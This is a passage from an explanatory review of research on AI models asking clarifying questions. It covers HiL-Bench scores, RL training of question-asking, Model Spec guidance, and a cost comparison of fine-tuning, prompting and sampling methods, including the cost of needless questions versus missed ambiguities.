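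Many blockers in HiL-Bench become visible only once work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the tasks. This makes HiL-Bench quite different from tests in which the model decides whether to ask as soon as it reads the request.

The table shows how often each agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, with all the details supplied or with the option to ask.

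| Model | SQL, details supplied | SQL, can ask | Software, details supplied | Software, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops overstate how poor the models' questions were, because missing one blocker is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers will find all four in a single attempt only 14% of the time. Given three attempts, it will find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's actual SQL result. The GPT models found only 14% to 27% of the blockers because they rarely asked questions.

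Trinh and colleagues used RL to train small LoRA weights for Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks from one domain at a time. Each question added 0.3 to the reward if it found a blocker and subtracted 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated, and the final reward also included the share of blockers found. Training improved precision, recall and success on new tasks in the same domain. Training on SQL also led to better questions in software tasks, and training on software tasks led to better questions in SQL, though these gains were smaller.

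This transfer is more impressive than AmbiTab's in one way, since fixing software is very different from writing a query. But both domains used the same simulated colleague and the same kinds of blockers, and each test had only 30 tasks. Every task also required several questions, so a model could do better just by asking more often. The rise in precision suggests that it learned more than that. Still, the reward encourages a lot of asking. With four blockers, a successful question adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 15%.

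Prompted models have since improved greatly. The best of the original four models succeeded on 24% of tasks. In the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, as of December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. The ranking and the paper aren't perfectly comparable, because some older models also score higher in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 24% to 38.3. But a change in the set-up that added 14 points for an old model can't account for a rise of more than 50.

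On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 1% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeded 32% of the time. The share of blockers found rose from 27% to 55%, while precision fell from 52% to 43%, so GPT-5.5 improved largely by asking about more things.

Newer models have not always scored higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3 in the ranking, below GPT-5.5's 39.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3, below Opus 4.7's 41.7. Each drop could be due to chance, but neither newer model shows any sign of progress. A model that completes nearly all of a set of fully specified tasks can also still fail many tasks that require it to ask questions. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on a set of fully specified software tasks, while it scores 57.0 on HiL-Bench. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks and agent software.

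A prompted model from late 2026 handles missing information far better than one from that spring, so anyone who can use the best models has less need to train their own. Nobody seems to have tested whether clarification training would still help those models, or how a small trained model compares with them on HiL-Bench.

### Prompted models are trained models too

The rise in HiL-Bench scores also doesn't show that general ability was enough, because developers have already trained frontier models extensively, perhaps including on when to ask questions. A user who only writes a prompt relies on that training, so comparing prompting with training partly compares the developer's training with the user's own.

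In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a similar default from the February 2025 version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

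Neither wording sets a threshold. Asking about one request in a hundred and asking about half of them could both count as asking when appropriate. The February default also has a low rank. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that rules with less authority can give way to what the user wants. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one despite a low-ranking policy against abuse. By the same logic, an instruction to ask more or fewer questions should normally override the default, and prompting for clarification relies on that override.

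A guideline describes intended behaviour, which can differ considerably from actual behaviour, as the very low rates of asking clarifying questions in ordinary use show. It also doesn't show what the training contained. Someone would have to train the same model with and without clarification examples to find out whether newer models ask better because they are more capable or because their developers taught them to. Only the developers can do this at that scale.

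## What each approach costs

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models cost one to two orders of magnitude less to run than prompted ones. That comparison leaves out the one-time cost of training. People who call prompting cheap usually mean that it is cheap to set up.

Both can be right. A full comparison also has to cover upkeep, and what users lose to needless questions and wrong answers.

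### Setting up a trained model

GPU time is the easiest part to price. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two hourly rates for the H100, a common data-centre GPU: $2.74 in an index of actual deals in mid-October, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists $2.73 at one marketplace. The lowest rate for the older A40 in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* is $0.378, but that may be too low to plan with, since the table's lowest H100 rate is $0.158, a small fraction of what buyers actually pay.

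The table uses $2.74 for an H100 and $0.378 for an A40. The "future-turn preferences" method scores a clarifying question by the answer it leads to.

| Training | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk, 7B model | 8 H100s, 22 hours of RL and 1.5 of SFT | 188 | $515 |
| CIGAsk, 3B model | 8 H100s, 10 hours of RL and 1.5 of SFT | 92 | $252 |
| Future-turn preferences, each run | 8 A40s, under 24 hours | under 192 | under $73 |
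| ClariEdge LoRA | 1 H100, time not published | – | $66 if it took a full day |

These are small sums, but they cover only the final runs. Li and colleagues trained at least five versions of the 7B model to find out which parts of CIGAsk mattered. If each took 22 hours of RL, those five runs would cost about $2,400. The future-turn method needs several models even if every run succeeds. For the version that chooses whether to ask, Zhang and colleagues trained separate models to play the user, to answer after a clarification and to supply candidate responses. That makes six runs, which would cost up to $435 in total.

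Simulating users adds to the cost of training. CIGAsk's RL ran for up to 300 steps, which would be up to 48,000 dialogues if each step used 32 questions with five dialogues per question. With up to three clarifying questions per dialogue, GPT-4o, which simulated the user, may have replied up to 144,000 times. Valdes Gonzalez found that prompting commercial models cost $463 to $2,702 per million requests. At those prices, the replies would cost between $67 and $389. This estimate is rough because the prices are for classifying text, and CIGAsk's simulator also had to read financial tables.

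Labels probably cost more than computing. *A Small Model Asks Better* reports a manual review of model-written questions for batches of 793 and 228 conversations, done to build ClariEdge's 3,509 training examples and its test set. People also checked the reference clarifications for all 1,071 ambiguous examples. If each of these roughly 2,100 checks took three minutes at $40 an hour, the total would be about $4,200, not including pay for the annotators who wrote questions from scratch. CIGAsk avoided this expense by using public datasets that already had labels, which often isn't an option for a company with its own documents and customers.

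Prompting also has set-up costs, though they are smaller than those of training. ClariEdge's baseline prompt is about 160 words long, and someone could write it in an hour. Testing whether it works requires a set of labelled requests, including clear ones that look ambiguous. A developer who skips this test saves money but won't know how often the model asks needless questions.

### Computation and delay on each request

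A plain prompt and a fine-tuned model each need one call to decide whether to ask a clarifying question, while methods that draw many samples need far more. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on vague requests to set up servers and networks. Each method could ask five yes-or-no questions before writing a design. The table shows the average tokens and time each method used per task.

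| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 2,500 tokens, 16 s | 1,800 tokens, 3 s |
| Write ten questions each time, pick the best | 10,000 tokens, 64 s | 8,200 tokens, 14 s |
| Write ten questions each time, pick the most typical | 10,600 tokens, 43 s | 8,600 tokens, 13 s |
| Draft ten designs, ask where they disagree | 35,800 tokens, 75 s | 31,800 tokens, 28 s |
| Information gain, from Kobalczyk and colleagues | – | 129,100 tokens, 303 s |

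The extra computation didn't reliably improve the results. When GPT-4o mini could ask 15 questions, asking directly used 2,200 tokens, and the final design scored 46.3 out of 100 for matching the intended structure. Picking the most typical question used 55,400 tokens and scored 38.2. Comparing draft designs scored highest, at 54.8, but used 93,800 tokens. Some of its lead came from returning one of the drafts as the final answer. When the final design was written the same way as in the other methods, it scored 49.1.

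*How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found similar waste in a task that doesn't involve clarification. It compared writing one database query with sampling several and choosing by agreement. Sampling several didn't improve accuracy, but it raised the average number of tokens per question from 472 to 2,358 and the 95th-percentile total time spent on model calls from 10.6 seconds to 50.

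Users don't have to wait for each sample in turn, because samples can run in parallel. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question ten times, then gets the ten answers in a new prompt and chooses whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. This takes eleven calls, but the delay can be close to that of two. Asking for concise answers also made the samples up to ten times shorter, with little loss of accuracy. But short answers often drop phrases such as "the FIFA World Cup was in", which show how the model interpreted the question.

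The ten answers made the final responses more accurate, partly because the models declined questions they would have got wrong. They were less useful for deciding when to ask a clarifying question. For four of the six models, a smaller share of the clarifying questions were in response to ambiguous requests than with a single prompt offering the same three choices. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell from 77% to 64%. Of all the requests, 58.5% were ambiguous.

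The compute needed for a single call also varies. In preliminary tests, Baan and colleagues found that letting Qwen3 reason before answering used seven times as many output tokens and raised accuracy by about 2 points. A prompt that makes a model think at length about ambiguity can therefore use nearly as much compute as sampling.

### How many requests repay the training

If F is the fixed cost of training, the number of requests needed to recover it is

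N = F / (cost per request without training − cost per request with training).

If the trained model isn't cheaper to run, no number of requests will recover the cost through computing alone.

The table works this out for fixed costs of $515, the GPU time for CIGAsk's 7B model, and $5,000, which allows for some labelling, simulator calls and failed runs. API prices come from Valdes Gonzalez, who prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the ten-sample method, the calculation assumes that every call costs the same, so training replaces eleven calls with one.

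| What the trained model replaces | Saving per million requests | Requests to recover $515 | Requests to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt on the same model | About $0 | Never | Never |
| One prompt on a large commercial model | $452–$2,695 | 190,000–1.1 million | 1.9–11 million |
| Ten samples and a decision on the same model | $4,632–$27,019 | 19,000–111,000 | 185,000–1.1 million |

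Training can't save much compared with a single prompt on the same model. Both need one call, and the trained model only avoids processing a short instruction. If it also asks more questions, it needs more calls and may cost more to run. The main exception is when training shortens the model's reasoning, as it did for the image-description assistant. Training can also save more when the prompt includes examples, which roughly quadrupled the input in Valdes Gonzalez's tests.

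Training saves money over a commercial model by making a smaller model good enough for the job. The figures in the table are optimistic because they assume a running cost of $7 to $11 per million requests, which Valdes Gonzalez measured for small classifiers that can label a request as ambiguous but can't write a clarifying question.

A model that writes questions usually needs a GPU, which costs money even when idle. Mills lists the L40S, a cheaper card that can hold a 3B or 7B model, at $0.97 an hour, or about $23 a day. That would pay for 8,600 to 50,000 prompted requests to a commercial model. A service with less daily traffic than that would spend more on renting a GPU than on prompting, however little the training cost.

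Training recovers its cost much sooner when the alternative is drawing ten samples, and a busy service could recover $515 within days. But this is a reason to train only if the developer would otherwise draw ten samples, and the detection results for sampling are often too weak to justify that. There are also cheaper substitutes for sampling. Yang and colleagues, who developed CLAIM, cite a method that uses the model's internal activations to estimate how much sampled answers would vary, without drawing the samples.

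### Upkeep and closed models

LoRA weights fit only one base model, so a developer who switches models has to train them again. The developer can reuse the labels if they describe what users mean. The IBM researchers trained three different models on the same ClariEdge examples, and a fourth would need only GPU time and testing.

Labels that describe what a model finds ambiguous transfer less well to other models. Zhang and colleagues found that basing training questions on Llama 2's own varied answers, rather than on human annotations, raised the final score by 2.4 points for Llama 2, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Gemma. Developers who rely on such data should probably regenerate it for each new base model.

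A new task can also require another training run. Li and colleagues trained a new CIGAsk model for each dataset, using that dataset's answers and ambiguity labels, although they present the method as working across datasets without separate tuning. For conversations about passages of text, they also added a small penalty per turn in the supervised stage to keep training stable. At $515 a run, four new models a year would cost about $2,000 in GPU time, which is less than paying an engineer for a few days to run and check them.

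Prompts need upkeep too. When a provider updates a commercial model, an instruction that used to produce a reasonable number of clarifying questions may produce too many. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a developer who has the model's weights can keep a fixed version, reproduce old results and go back if an update causes problems. Revising a prompt is still much quicker than retraining, but someone has to notice that the prompt has stopped working.

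Some providers offer fine-tuning for some closed models, but a developer can't train a model that is available only through prompts. They also can't read its activations, which rules out probes. Sampling still works, as Baan and colleagues showed with Gemini.

Developers can also put a small trained model in front of the closed one. The ClariEdge LoRA can check a request before the system searches for documents, and again before the main model answers. This adds one or two small calls to every clear request, and the developer still pays for the closed model's answer. Unless the small model replaces a separate call to the large one, it raises the computing bill and is worth adding only if it reduces mistakes enough to justify the expense.

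### Pricing the mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people each make a request, and 100 of the requests are ambiguous while the other 900 are clear. The table applies the error rates from *A Small Model Asks Better* to these requests.

| Model | Ambiguities missed | Needless questions | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 7 | 248 | 341 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 52 | 86 | 134 |
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 9 | 5 | 96 |
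| Always asks | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Never asks | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol detects two more ambiguities than the fine-tuned model but asks about 243 more needless questions. If all 900 clear requests were hard negatives, it would ask 433 more needless questions than the fine-tuned model (467 versus 34).

To compare the models, let W be the cost of a wrong answer after a missed ambiguity and Q the cost of interrupting someone with a question:

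total cost = W × (ambiguities missed) + Q × (questions asked).

This assumes that a model always answers an ambiguous request wrongly if it doesn't ask a question, and that asking always settles what the user meant. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a question, the total is 475Q for GPT-5.6 Sol and 269Q for the fine-tuned model. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lower total only if a wrong answer is more than about 127 times as bad as a question.

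By that point, though, asking every time is better than using either model. It overtakes the fine-tuned model when a wrong answer is more than about 105 times as bad as a question. Always asking suits actions such as deleting files, where a mistake can easily be thousands of times as bad as a confirmation. Never asking is best if a wrong answer is about as bad as a question, as when a user can see at once that the assistant means the wrong film and correct it.

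Which model does better also depends on how common ambiguous requests are. The table shows how large the penalty for a wrong answer must be before GPT-5.6 Sol beats the fine-tuned model.

| Share of requests that are ambiguous | Wrong answer must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,400 questions |
| 10% | 127 questions |
| 50% | 15 questions |
| 90% | 2.6 questions |

When most requests are ambiguous, a model has few chances to ask needless questions, so catching slightly more ambiguities becomes worthwhile. The exact thresholds are very uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol caught only two more of the 104 ambiguous test questions than the fine-tuned model did (97 versus 95). If GPT-5.6 Sol had caught one more, it would have been the cheapest option for some costs even when only 10% of requests are ambiguous. The difference in needless questions is much larger and much less likely to be due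 to chance.

Computing costs are small compared with the value of users' time. If a needless question takes 15 seconds and a user's time is worth $20 an hour, each question costs about 8 cents. The 243 extra questions from GPT-5.6 Sol would then cost users about $20 per 1,000 requests, whereas prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost Valdes Gonzalez $0.46 to $2.70 per 1,000. If the fine-tuned model's two extra misses cost $1 each, it would still save users about $18 per 1,000 requests. That would recover a $5,000 investment after about 270,000 requests, even with no saving on computing. The savings may not appear in the developer's accounts, because they go to users while the developer pays for the training.

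A better prompt could achieve some of the same saving at a much lower cost. On these assumptions, lowering the rate of needless questions by 10 percentage points saves users $7.50 per 1,000 requests. It makes sense to spend a day revising the prompt and testing it on clear requests before paying for labels and training.

Developers often don't know how much a wrong answer harms their users or how much a question inconveniences them, and both vary. Zhang and Choi argue that an assistant should ask often when the stakes are high and seldom when time is short, so they test methods under a fixed budget of questions. With a budget of 100 questions per 1,000 requests, the fine-tuned model's 96 would fit, but GPT-5.6 Sol would need a way to choose which of its 341 to ask. If the budget changes often, developers could avoid retraining each time by using a model like the one Berant and colleagues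 trained, which takes the penalty for asking a question from the prompt.
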